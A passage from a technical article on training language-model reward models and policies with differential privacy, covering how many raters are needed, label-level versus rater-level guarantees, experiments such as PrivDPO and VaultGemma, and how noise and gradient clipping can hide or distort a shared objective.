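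The limit matters much more when the objective rarely changes a rater's choice. Suppose the developer may have told raters to favour a certain drug company. Without that instruction nobody would choose an answer that promotes the company, and with it a fraction α = 1% of raters would. If the developer published the raw choices, a single promotional one would prove the instruction was given, so a few hundred raters would be enough. Differential privacy prevents one person's data from being conclusive, and in the central model it multiplies the number of raters needed by about 1/ε. In the local model at ε = 1, that number rises from the order of 1/α to the order of 1/α², or from hundreds to tens of thousands, because false reports of the rare choice far outnumber true ones. The rates given by Pensia and colleagues imply that local privacy adds few raters for such a pattern only when e^ε reaches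 about 1/α, which here means an ε of about 4.6.

They also find that weakening the privacy guarantee doesn't always improve accuracy much. If raters have three options, say A, B and "no preference", then for some pairs of objectives, raising ε above 1 makes almost no difference to accuracy over a wide range of ε, so a developer who did this would reduce the raters' privacy for almost no benefit.

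In the central model, for any two objectives and any ε below 1, privacy multiplies the number of raters needed to tell them apart by at most the order of 1/ε. A method called sample-and-aggregate shows why. The developer splits the raters into groups, each large enough to identify the objective without privacy, and takes one verdict from each group. Changing one rater's data can change only one verdict, so adding noise of about 1/ε verdicts to the tally protects every rater, and a few times 1/ε groups are enough to make the correct objective clear despite the noise. Central privacy can therefore increase the number of raters needed to identify a distinguishable objective, but it can't make identification impossible.

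### From one question to a reward model

A reward model must score responses that no rater has seen, so it has to do more than choose between two objectives. Cho and Sun analyse a simplified reward model in which a fixed language model turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Learning the objective then means estimating the d weights from n comparisons.

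They judge the result by the policy's shortfall. A policy's value is its average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the shortfall is the difference between its value and that of a policy built from the true reward. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall of their private method is at most on the order of

η · (d/n + d/(n²ε²))

where η again sets how much drift the developer tolerates. The d/n term is ordinary statistical error, and the other term is the price of privacy. The pattern is the same as for the published share, where sampling error was about 1/√n and the Laplace noise about 1/(nε). Squaring those two quantities and multiplying by the number of weights gives the two terms. The fast 1/n² decline depends on the training loss curving upwards in every direction, so that a noisy estimate has only one low point to settle around.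 Without that curvature, the price of privacy would typically fall only as fast as 1/n.

The two terms are equal at n = 1/ε², which is one comparison at ε = 1, 100 at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. Taken at face value, this result implies that privacy barely reduces accuracy in any project of realistic size.

Cho and Sun also prove a limit on every private method. They imagine two versions of the raters' preferences that differ only in which response is better for one rare kind of prompt. Only a few comparisons reveal which version is true, and a few comparisons can't change a private method's output much. A private method therefore needs more of these comparisons than an ordinary method would.

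Once n exceeds 1/ε², this limit matches the performance of their own method up to logarithmic factors, so little improvement is possible. Below 1/ε², the two match only if n is also at least about d/ε. Both conditions can hold only when d is smaller than 1/ε, which at ε = 0.1 means fewer than ten features. A reward model built on a language model usually has thousands. For models of that size, the theory leaves open how well the best private method can do when noise dominates, and Cho and Sun don't claim that their result is tight there.

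The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The comparisons are independent, with both responses drawn from the original model.
- The true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features.
- The comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space.
- No policy under consideration makes any response more than a fixed number of times likelier than the original model did.

Developers often train a weighted sum on top of a frozen language model, so the linear reward is a plausible design, though the raters' real preferences may not fit it. The assumption that the data vary in every direction is easier to violate. If every response in the medical project that recommends a doctor is also polite, and every other response is rude, no one can tell from the data which quality the raters were rewarding. Hiring another million raters to judge the same pairs wouldn't help, with or without privacy. The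 last assumption fails if the developer wants behaviour that the original model almost never shows, because the raters will hardly ever see it.

The formula also omits constants that turn out to be large. In one of Cho and Sun's simulations, which used artificial data and only a few features, the average shortfall with 1,000 comparisons was about 0.043 at ε = 1 and 0.020 at ε = 2. Raising ε therefore cut the shortfall by about half, even though the formula puts 1,000 comparisons far past the crossover at both settings, where ε should hardly matter. If the formula is right apart from its constants, noise caused about 70% of the shortfall at ε = 1, and the crossover there was closer to 2,500 comparisons than to one. Two averages are weak evidence for the value of a constant, but they are a good reason not to plan a project around n = 1/ε².

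The difference matters in the medical project. The theorem's guarantee covers one comparison at a time, so giving Ana a total ε of about 1 means training at ε = 0.02 per comparison, with δ smaller still. The bare formula puts the crossover at 2,500 comparisons, well below the project's 50,000, but the constant from the simulation would put it above six million. A developer who wants to protect whole raters would do better with a method designed for that.

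### Fifty comparisons from each rater

Zhang and colleagues study this case. From here on, n is the number of raters and m is the number of comparisons that each of them makes. The measure of error is the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. They show that any method with a guarantee for each whole rater must, for some set of true weights, have an average error at least on the order of

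d/√(nm) + √d/(√m · n · ε)

The first term is the statistical error from nm comparisons, and the second is the error due to privacy. Both shrink as m grows, so under this formula a method could learn more from Ana's 50 comparisons than from one, even though a single privacy budget covers all 50.

Randomised response, by contrast, becomes less accurate as each rater answers more questions. It splits Ana's privacy budget across her m labels, so the error it can guarantee is on the order of d√m/(√n · ε). At ε = 0.02 per label, each answer is worth 1/10,000 of an unrandomised one, so her 50 answers together are worth 0.005. All 50,000 comparisons in the project contain about as much information as five unrandomised ones. If the developer had asked each rater a single question at ε = 1, the 1,000 answers would have been worth more than 200.

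Local privacy requires fewer raters if each rater randomises a single summary of her labels instead of every label. Ana could work out which kind of answer she chose more often in her 50 comparisons and randomise only that reply, at ε = 1. Suppose raters choose the doctor answer 85% of the time under the original instructions and 15% under the home-treatment ones. Eleven such replies would be enough to identify the instructions 95% of the time. But one bit from each rater would contribute little to training a reward model with thousands of weights.

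The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose works in the central model and takes advantage of agreement among the raters. At each training step, the method:

1. Averages the gradient over all of a rater's comparisons, which gives one gradient per rater.
2. Checks, with some noise, whether most of these averages lie close together, and stops if they don't.
3. Drops raters whose averages have too few others nearby.
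4. Averages the rest and adds noise in proportion to how tightly they cluster.

If all the raters share the same underlying reward, their averages move closer together as m grows, with a typical spread of about 1/√m. Once the outliers are removed, no remaining rater can change the result by much, so less noise is enough to hide each one. Ordinary DP-SGD doesn't benefit from the shared objective in this way, because it adds noise in proportion to a fixed cap, however closely the raters agree.

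That advantage shrinks if the raters want different things. Asking each nurse and patient more questions would clarify each person's view, but it wouldn't make the two groups agree. The analysis assumes a single reward for everyone, so it doesn't cover this case.

The privacy term in the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove for their method is also larger than the theoretical limit by a factor of about d, as they acknowledge. One constant in their theorem measures how well the comparisons cover the feature space, and it can shrink in proportion to 1/d. Suppose there are 1,000 raters and 1,000 features, with ε = 1. Leaving aside the other constants, the privacy term is a thousandth of the statistical term in the theoretical limit, but as large as the statistical term in the guarantee for the actual method. The privacy term for the best possible method lies between these two values.

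If the budget pays for a fixed total of 50,000 comparisons, the privacy term in the limit grows with √m, where m is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The term is about seven times larger with 1,000 raters who make 50 comparisons each than with 50,000 raters who make one each. A developer who cares about privacy should therefore spread the work over as many raters as it can afford to train.

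### Privacy from the policy's own randomness

A language model usually picks its answers at random, which gives raters a little protection even if nobody adds noise. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measure this protection in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the usual measure of drift in the penalty that keeps a policy near the original model. The exact policy weights each response by e^(η·r), where r is the estimated reward, so a label that moves r slightly can multiply the probability of any response only by a factor close to 1, as differential privacy requires. This weighting has the same form as the exponential mechanism, a standard private method that picks options at random and favours those with higher scores.

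If the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space well, one sampled response satisfies label-level differential privacy with ε on the order of ηd/n, where n is the number of comparisons. For the medical project, with 1,000 features, η = 1, good coverage and rewards between −1 and 1, ε is about 0.34. The constant rises steeply with the range of the rewards. If they run from −3 to 3, ε is about 16.

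The guarantee covers only one response. Under simple composition, each further response adds the same privacy loss, so 100 responses raise the favourable figure from 0.34 to 34, and a public system may answer millions of questions. The result also does not protect labels if the developer publishes the model. A policy built from a privately trained reward model avoids both problems, because anyone can sample from it indefinitely as post-processing, with no further privacy loss.

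Still, the formula illustrates how disclosure about each label can decrease while disclosure about the shared reward increases. As n grows, each answer matters less, which lowers the guaranteed ε for each label and improves the estimate of the shared reward.

### When an objective is "fully learnable"

For any fixed ε above zero, the error in learning a shared objective under differential privacy goes to zero as the number of raters grows, provided the comparisons test the relevant differences and the model can represent them. A developer might call the objective fully learnable in this sense, but a particular project may still have too few raters.

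Suppose the medical project asks each of its 1,000 raters one question at ε = 1. An 85–15 preference would be unmistakable under either model of privacy. A 55–45 preference would still be clear if the developer added the noise, because the standard error would be about 1.6 points. If the raters added the noise themselves, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and the developer would misidentify the majority answer about 7% of the time. The developer would then need about 4,700 raters to reduce the standard error to 1.6 points.

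## What happens when models are actually trained this way?

Researchers have trained several language models on real preference data with differential privacy, mostly in 2025 and 2026. The models can still learn most of the preferences that raters share when the guarantee covers a single label. But at least one model was worse after training than before when the guarantee covered everything that one rater contributed.

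Most of these experiments test a model on held-out comparisons, which raters judged but the researchers kept out of training. The model gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the response that the rater chose. Guessing gets 50% right. Even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%, because raters disagree. If the better response led by one point in every pair, a model that gave every response its true score would match only 73% of the raters' choices.

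Held-out accuracy measures how often the reward model agrees with the raters, which is only a proxy for whether it learned what the developer wanted. If most raters in the medical project favoured longer answers, a reward model that scored longer answers higher would be more accurate, and a developer who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice the bias. The held-out pairs also resemble the training pairs, so high accuracy is weak evidence of how the model will perform on unfamiliar prompts.

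Many of the experiments use HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 161,000 comparisons that Anthropic used to train models to be helpful and harmless. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, trained three models of about three billion parameters on this data without noise. The models got 62.5%, 64.8% and 66.2% of the held-out pairs right, so a private model that scores 60% is only a few points below a realistic ceiling.

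### Adding noise to the reward model

Cho and Sun sampled 40,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, trained on 32,000 of them and tested on the other 8,000. They froze Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained only a weighted sum on top, with 2,049 adjustable numbers. Their privacy guarantee covers one whole record. Averaged over three runs, the private reward model got 58.9% of the held-out pairs right at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2.

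Quadrupling ε gained less than one percentage point, barely more than the variation between runs. Cho and Sun attribute the plateau to the frozen model. Less noise gives a better estimate of the weights, but a weighted sum of fixed features is limited in what it can express. They don't report results for the same reward model trained without noise, which would have tested this explanation. The 62–66% that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from somewhat larger models trained on about five times as much data, so much of the gap may not be due to privacy.

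Cho and Sun also trained policies privately on the same data, using two methods that did little better than guessing. The first applied DP-SGD directly to DPO, which trains a policy without a separate reward model, and scored about 52% at all three values of ε. The second trained a private reward model on half of the data and a private policy on the other half, and scored about 53%.

This comparison is less fair than it looks because the metrics differ. Cho and Sun tested the reward model by comparing the scores it gave the two responses. A policy doesn't give such scores, so they checked which response it was more likely to produce. Each extra word in a response multiplies its probability by another number below one, so this test tends to favour the shorter response whatever the policy has learned. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing each probability by the one the starting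 model gave, which leaves only the change from training.

Even on that fairer measure, private policy training does badly. Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to DPO with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B at ε = 16, which is far too weak a guarantee for most purposes. Accuracy was 55%, against 64% without noise. The average gap between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses was 0.01, against 0.39 without noise, so the model had barely learned to favor the chosen responses. Changing the cap on the gradients made no clear difference. Training also took six times as long, because DP-SGD processes each record's gradient separately.

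One likely reason is that the policies in Cho and Sun's experiment had 102,400 parameters, 50 times as many as the reward model. DP-SGD adds noise to each one. With the same noise per parameter, the total noise is about seven times as large, while the cap on the length of each record's contribution stays the same.

Earlier, in 2023, Fan Wu, Huseyin Inan and four colleagues had added noise at even more stages, using DP-SGD for the initial fine-tuning, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Cho and Sun explain that this forced Wu's team to use each batch only once during reinforcement learning, because repeated passes over the same data complicate the privacy accounting. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that a new private optimiser gave better results than DP-SGD-based methods, so some of the weakness may come from the choice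 of optimiser rather than from private policies as such.

Noise can also leave a policy worse than the model it started from. Cho and Sun measured how often this happened in simulations with artificial data, using ε = 1 and 30 runs for each setting. Their method builds the policy from a private reward model. With 1,000 comparisons and a strong penalty for drift, its policy fell below the starting model in 7% of runs, while a policy trained directly with DP-SGD did so in every run. With 100 comparisons and the same penalty, their method failed in 87% of runs. With 100 comparisons and a weaker penalty, direct training did better than their method, failing in 30% of runs rather than 80%.

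One example from their HH-RLHF test illustrates what the private reward model had learned. A user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive, and the rater preferred the response that said the number was not available. Cho and Sun sampled several answers from the original Gemma model and had the reward model, trained at ε = 1, pick the best. It picked an invented phone number when given two or four candidates, perhaps because they included no good refusal, and a refusal when given 8, 16 or 32. One prompt proves little, but someone who saw many such choices could guess that the developer wanted the system to withhold contact details, without learning who had rated what.

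### Adding noise only to the labels

If the prompts and responses are already public, only the label needs protection, and much less noise is enough. Jiang and colleagues built a method called PrivDPO on this basis. In ordinary DPO, each comparison pushes the policy towards the response that the rater chose. The strength of the push, s, is 0.5 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the policy comes to agree with the rater. If the rater had chosen the other response, the push would have run along the same line in the opposite direction, with strength 1 − s. The label therefore affects a single number, and PrivDPO adds noise to that number alone. It replaces s with

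- s + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- s − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

Suppose the policy's first training label comes from Ana, and ε = 1. There is a 73% chance that the policy gets a push of 1.08 towards the response she chose, about twice the normal strength, and a 27% chance that it gets an equally strong push the other way. If she had chosen the other response, the probabilities of these two pushes would be swapped, so one push reveals little about her choice. But the average push is exactly 0.5 towards the response she chose, the same as without noise. Over many thousands of comparisons, the pushes in the wrong direction largely cancel out.

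Jiang and colleagues present this as an improvement on flipping the labels at random, and PrivDPO did beat their randomised-response baseline. That baseline, however, trains on the flipped labels as if they were all true. Zhang and colleagues describe a loss that corrects for the known flip rate, and with it the two methods turn out to be nearly the same. If p is the probability of a true label, a label that survives unflipped gives a push of

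p·s + (1 − p)(1 − s) = (2p − 1) · [s + 1/(e^ε − 1)]

which is PrivDPO's first value multiplied by a constant. A flipped label gives the second value, multiplied by the same constant. Raters could therefore flip their own labels before sending them, and the developer could compute PrivDPO's updates without ever holding a true answer. The results for PrivDPO are in effect results for the local model as well, where the theory predicts that privacy costs the most.

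On HH-RLHF, the accuracy on held-out pairs was as follows.

| Model | No noise | ε = 1 per label | ε = 0.5 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |

At ε = 1, the Qwen and Llama models kept about 92% of the improvement over guessing achieved by training without noise, and Pythia kept 78%. At ε = 0.5, the three kept between 55% and 69%. These results are roughly what the formula for randomised response predicts. With 161,000 comparisons, labels protected at ε = 1 are about as informative as 34,000 noise-free ones, and labels protected at ε = 0.5 are about as informative as 10,000. Either number is enough to teach a model a widely shared preference.

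These preferences were weaker in the private models. At ε = 1, Pythia's average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses was about half as large as without noise. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the models' answers at ε = 0.5. The private models won 61% to 75% of comparisons against versions trained on the same text without labels, depending on the model, and 40% to 49% against versions trained on the true labels.

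Larger models generally performed better under the noise. At ε = 0.5, accuracy rose from 59.4% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 65.6% for the one with 14 billion, and was 65.2% at 32 billion. Most of these figures come from a single run, although the few runs that Jiang and colleagues repeated varied by only about one percentage point. They also warn that the models' original developers may already have trained on public preference data such as HH-RLHF. In that case, a model may need fewer private labels to recover a preference already present in its earlier training data, and a company teaching a new objective should expect less favourable results.

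Jiang and colleagues also protect the raters' labels during the fine-tuning that comes before preference training. Developers usually fine-tune on the preferred responses alone, so that the model learns the style of the dataset. Without added noise, this reveals the labels, however carefully the developer protects them later. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune on both responses equally, which reveals nothing about which one the rater chose.

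*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) takes the separation of labels from text further. Its method, DPPrefSyn, trains reward models privately on the raters' data, generates new responses to public prompts, and uses the reward models to pick the preferred ones. According to the paper, the resulting synthetic preferences perform competitively with real ones. Because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, a developer could publish them and let others train on them by any method without further weakening the raters' privacy. Doing so would also publish the developer's objective in the form a competitor could most easily use.

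### Do the raters' answers still leak?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use a trained model to find out how a rater had judged a particular pair. Their attacker knows the prompt and both responses, and guesses that the rater chose the response that the model scores higher. This would often work even for a rater who took no part, because the model has learned what raters tend to choose. To measure the extra leakage from taking part, they computed

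(success on training pairs, after minus before) − (success on held-out pairs, after minus before)

where "before" refers to a model that has never seen the labels. Whatever the attacker can infer because raters in general would make the same choice appears in both brackets and cancels out. What remains is the part that differential privacy is supposed to limit.

For ordinary DPO, the attack's extra success was 9.8 percentage points on HH-RLHF, 7.4 on a set of summaries and 9.6 on UltraFeedback. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, it fell to 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 points. Randomised response without the correction did about as well, which suggests that the protection comes from the noise rather than anything specific to PrivDPO. The same amount of noise had preserved more than half of the improvement in held-out accuracy, so the shared preference was still easy to detect even though this attack could barely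 detect individual answers.

The attack is simple, and a cleverer attacker might extract more, but the guarantee limits how much more. At ε = 0.5, someone who began undecided about a single label could end up at most 62% sure of it, whatever method they used.

Membership inference is a different attack, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) developed a version for preference data and found that models trained with DPO were more vulnerable than those trained with reinforcement learning and a separate reward model, because DPO tends to overfit to its training comparisons. Cho and Sun, Jiang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues do not report whether such attacks were less successful against their private models.

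There is no reason to assume that they would for a label-level guarantee. PrivDPO's first stage trains on every prompt and response without noise. An attacker might therefore detect that a particular comparison was in the dataset while learning almost nothing about which response the rater preferred. This matters most to people like the engineer with Parkinson's, whose private information is in the prompt.

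### Protecting everything that one rater contributed

All the successes so far protect a single label or record, which gives much weaker protection to a rater like Ana, who contributed 50. Jiang and colleagues leave protecting everything a user contributed to future work.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a public dataset of Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a label for the better one. They simulated 1,800 users with 50 comparisons each, 90,000 in all, and protected all of a user's labels together. They trained a private reward model using the method that drops outlying raters and adds noise according to how closely the rest agree. They then used the reward model to train Gemma-2-2B by reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 compared the resulting model's summaries with those of the model before preference training.

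The new model won 63% of the comparisons at ε = 8 but 39% at ε = 3. If training had changed nothing, it would have won about 50%, so training on the raters' labels at ε = 3 made the summaries worse. The other private methods tested also fell below 50%. Protecting individual raters therefore lost the designer's objective even at ε = 3, which is three times the value that Near and Darais regard as strong privacy. The likely cause is that a reward model made mostly of noise still gives confident scores, and reinforcement learning trains the new model to maximize them.

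Zhang and colleagues report how much noise the method would add at ε = 1, but not a win rate. With 50 comparisons per user, the noise is 0.19 at ε = 8, where training worked, and 0.46 at ε = 3, where it failed. At ε = 1 it is 2.43, about five times the level at which training failed. Ordinary DP-SGD with one capped gradient per user would add 2.40, so exploiting agreement among raters no longer reduces the noise at ε = 1.

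The same figures suggest that using more raters would help. If each rater makes five comparisons instead of 50 and the total stays the same, the developer needs ten times as many raters, and the noise at ε = 3 drops to 0.14, which is lower than the level at which training succeeded. Nobody appears to have tested this by training a model, but theory also favours spreading a fixed number of comparisons over as many people as possible. The failure at ε = 3 is better evidence that 1,800 raters were too few than that rater-level privacy can't work.

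The task may be easier with simulated users than with real ones, because the method needs less noise when users agree. If researchers assign comparisons to simulated users without regard to who made them, each user's comparisons are a random sample from the same pool, so the users differ only by chance. Real raters have different tastes and misread instructions in different ways, so protecting them would probably take more noise.

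In their other experiment, 2,500 simulated users made ten comparisons each, and the goal was to write positive film reviews. The task is narrow, but unlike with the summaries, Zhang and colleagues could check directly whether the model met its true objective, because a separate sentiment classifier served as that objective. They did not have to rely on agreement with raters. For the same amount of drift from the starting model, the reviews were more positive at ε = 8 than at ε = 3, and their method did better than the other private methods at both. A developer with a real product rarely has such a classifier, and would need raters much less if it did.

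### Private training outside the laboratory

Large companies have also begun to release systems that rely on the difference between one person's data and a common pattern, although neither of the two examples here learns from hired raters. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee of ε ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

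Google explains that the model can generally provide a fact that appears in many training sequences, but if a fact appears in only one, the model will answer questions much as if it had never been trained on that sequence. Google also prompted the model with the openings of passages from its training data and found no detectable tendency to complete them word for word.

Private training considerably reduced VaultGemma's abilities, which Google compared to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. But pretraining has to teach a model grammar, facts and reasoning from noisy gradients, whereas preference learning starts from a model that already has these and often only has to teach it which of its existing behaviours to favour. That is one reason a reward model with 2,049 weights could do reasonably well at ε = 0.5.

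The guarantee weakens for a person whose address appears in many sequences, as it does for Ana with her 50 comparisons. In the medical project, the preference for seeing a doctor is like a fact that appears in tens of thousands of sequences, so a model trained this way would probably retain it.

Apple uses the local model to learn what its users already have in common, not to tell them what to prefer. In April 2025, it described how it learns which requests are popular in Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji from a written description. Apple queries a random selection of devices, whose owners have agreed to share analytics, to find out whether a certain fragment of a request has appeared on them. The devices reply by randomised response. Apple sets the rate of random answers so that hundreds of people must use the same term before the company can discover it.

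For longer text such as emails, Apple first writes synthetic messages on many topics and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sends these lists to participating devices, which compare them with a sample of the owner's recent emails and report, with noise added, which synthetic message is closest. The emails never leave the device. Apple can then see which messages were chosen most often across all devices and use them to improve features such as email summaries. The method is meant to let Apple learn that thousands of people write to arrange tennis matches, without learning that one person wrote about an illness nobody else mentions.

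## When does the noise hide or distort a shared objective?

Apple can't discover a popular Genmoji request until hundreds of people have made it. Other differentially private systems also have a threshold, though usually a gradual one. The noise hides a pattern unless enough people share it, and how many are enough depends on ε and on what the developer is trying to learn.

### How large a group can hide

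Suppose n raters each answer one yes-or-no question, and the developer publishes the share of "yes" answers with Laplace noise. If k raters switch from no to yes, the share rises by k/n. The noise is typically about 1/(nε), so it matches that rise when k = 1/ε, regardless of the number of raters. The noise therefore hides a switch by a group much smaller than 1/ε, but not by one much larger.

At ε = 0.1 the threshold is ten raters, and the noise is typically 0.1 percentage points. Imagine an observer who knows everyone else's answers and wants to know whether a certain group said yes or no. If both were equally likely beforehand, the observer's best guess is right this often:

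| Raters in the group | Shift in the published share | Observer guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 points | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1 points | 70% |
| 200 | 2 points | 99.998% |

Real observers rarely know everyone else's answers. If opinion is evenly split, a new sample of 10,000 raters changes the count by about 50 through chance alone, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a rise of 30 came from a group or from chance. This variation hides small groups even without differential privacy. It doesn't hide a group that gives an answer nobody else would give, such as one promoting a drug company, and the threshold is then close to 1/ε again.

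In the local model, the threshold is about √n/ε, or 1,000 raters in this example, so even the group of 200 would be hard to detect.

### Why a reward model needs a larger group

A reward model has thousands of weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to all of them at every step. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, give the amount for training that uses the whole dataset at each of T steps. With a cap of C on each gradient, the noise on each weight of the average gradient has a standard deviation of

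C · √(2T · ln(1/δ)) / (nε)

If k raters push the model in the same direction at every step, together they can move it by at most T · kC/n over T steps. The noise takes a new random direction at each step and partly cancels, so it grows only by a factor of √T. The comparison then doesn't depend on the number of steps, and the group's maximum push equals the noise in that direction when k = √(2 · ln(1/δ)) / ε. With δ at one in a million, k is about 5.3/ε, or 53 raters at ε = 0.1.

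The model also receives noise in every other direction, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Cho and Sun's reward model had 2,049 weights, so the total noise would be 45 times as long as the noise in one direction. Matching that total would take about 2,400 raters. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) finds the same contrast in general error bounds, which depend explicitly on the number of parameters for private methods but not for non-private ones.

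The figure of 2,400 is pessimistic, partly because the error depends on how many independent directions the data vary in, as Song and colleagues prove for models built on a weighted sum. If the responses vary in only 50 directions, the multiplier is about 7 instead of 45, because noise in the other directions doesn't change any scores.

An observer who suspects that the developer favours a drug company can also test just the one direction that separates promotional answers from the rest. The noise in that direction is only as large as the combined influence of 53 raters, so several hundred raters could leave a detectable preference in a reward model that the noise had otherwise ruined.

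### A panel of 40

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help produce the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. Other panels may be far larger, but this one is a useful test of how much rater-level privacy would distort the results from a small team.

Noise would do little to hide a shared preference on a single yes-or-no question. At ε = 1, it would typically shift the measured share by 2.5 percentage points, far too little to obscure an 85–15 preference.

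For a reward model with 2,049 weights, however, the formula above gives total noise at ε = 1 equal to the combined contribution of about 240 raters in perfect agreement. The signal from 40 such raters would be one-sixth as large, and the developer would need an ε of about 6 for it to match the noise. The experiment in which private training made a model's summaries worse at ε = 3 had 1,800 simulated raters. With 40 raters, the noise in the average gradient would be 45 times as large at the same ε.

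Protecting single comparisons instead would do little for the raters. If 40 people made the medical project's 50,000 comparisons, ε = 1 per comparison would add up to ε = 1,250 per rater. Recruiting more raters would work better, because the same 240 would be 2.4% of a panel of 10,000.

An ε of 0.025 would hide a 40-person panel's objective as well as an ε of 0.1 hides a ten-person panel's, and the developer would again learn almost nothing.

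### Minority views and rare situations

A large panel doesn't help if only a small part of the data expresses the preference. Suppose the developer of the medical system wants it to tell users with chest pain to call an ambulance, and each of the 1,000 raters sees one chest-pain question among their 50 comparisons. Rater-level training averages each person's gradient over all 50. If the gradients are of similar size, the chest-pain questions together contribute about as much to the update as 20 raters would if all their comparisons were about chest pain, even though all 1,000 raters agree on the answer.

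Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) provide the classic evidence on rare cases in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using about 6,000 images of each digit except 8, which they cut from 5,851 images to 500. Without differential privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it still recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s. With only 50 images of 8s, the network could not learn the digit at any ε below 10.

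The rough formula fits these results surprisingly well. For a network with 431,000 parameters, it gives a threshold of about 550 images, close to the 500 that the network learned badly. The match may be partly coincidence, since the formula assumes training on the whole dataset at once.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in text. They trained a classifier to judge the mood of 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Its accuracy on the first group was almost perfect with or without differential privacy, but privacy reduced its accuracy much more on the second. Group size alone doesn't determine the loss, though. In a test with wildlife photographs, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare.

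Later work makes the effect look less inevitable. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) compared groups in six datasets at ε = 5 and found that DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap in four. The result also depended on the measure. In an income dataset, the gap between men and women widened in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. Choosing settings specifically for private training narrowed the accuracy gap in three datasets but removed the effect of privacy in only one.

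Starting from a capable model seems to help more. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took a network trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it privately on chest X-rays at ε = 8. The gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were on average no larger than without privacy. In their tests on everyday images, a larger pre-trained network also did better than a smaller one, so judging the problem by parameter count can exaggerate it.

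*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for both kinds of result, though only for a simple network. Its upper limit on the error due to privacy doubles if either a group's share of the data or the strength of the group's identifying features relative to the noise halves. The paper also finds that pre-training helps less when the public and private data have different features. By that reasoning, "call an ambulance for chest pain" should survive more noise than an arbitrary company rule, because a pre-trained language model already connects chest pain with emergencies.

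One remedy is to copy the rare records, but this gives the people who supplied them more influence than the ordinary privacy calculation covers. Collecting new records from more people avoids this problem. Other methods set a separate cap for each group, but the developer then has to know each rater's group, which raters may not want to disclose.

Minority views can be underweighted even without noise. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single reward model trained on pooled preferences gives each view influence in proportion to its frequency, and proposes separating the reward learning for different kinds of preference. Under rater-level privacy, noise would affect each group's model more because it would be trained on fewer raters.

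If training misses the ambulance rule in this way, an attacker can't recover it from the model, and the patient with chest pain doesn't get the advice. The noise has hidden that part of the objective by preventing the system from learning it, though the rule would still be in the rating instructions.

### The cap favours typical ratings

The noise averages zero, so it makes the learned objective less precise without pushing it in any particular direction. *Bias-Aware Minimisation* (Knolle, Dorfman and colleagues, 2023) proves that all the bias in DP-SGD's gradient estimate comes from the cap on each example's gradient. Recruiting more raters averages out the noise but does not remove this bias.

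*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives a small example of how clipping can distort a shared objective. Training tries to find the number closest to three data points, −3, −3 and 9, by minimising the squared distances. The correct answer is their average, 1. At that point the two low values each pull the estimate down with a strength of 4 and the high value pulls it up with a strength of 8, so the pulls balance. Clipping with a cap of 1 reduces all three pulls to 1, so the two low values together outweigh the high one. The estimate then falls to −2.5, close to the majority.

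The same thing can happen to a preference. Suppose raters choose the doctor answer in 85 of every 100 comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison pushes the score towards the rater's choice, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the other choice. When the model predicts 85%, the 85 typical choices push up with a strength of 0.15 each, and the 15 unusual ones push down with a strength of 0.85 each. Both sides total 12.75, so they balance. A cap of 0.5 leaves the typical choices alone but weakens the unusual ones, and the prediction rises to 91%. With a cap of 0.1, it rises to 98%. An observer would still identify the objective correctly but would think the raters agreed much more than they did.

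The cap's effect also depends on the unit of privacy. If every rater departs from the instructions in about 15% of their own comparisons, averaging each rater's gradients before applying the cap lets most of the opposing gradients cancel, so the prediction stays close to 85%. If 15% of the raters always choose the other answer, averaging doesn't prevent the cap from reducing their influence, as before.

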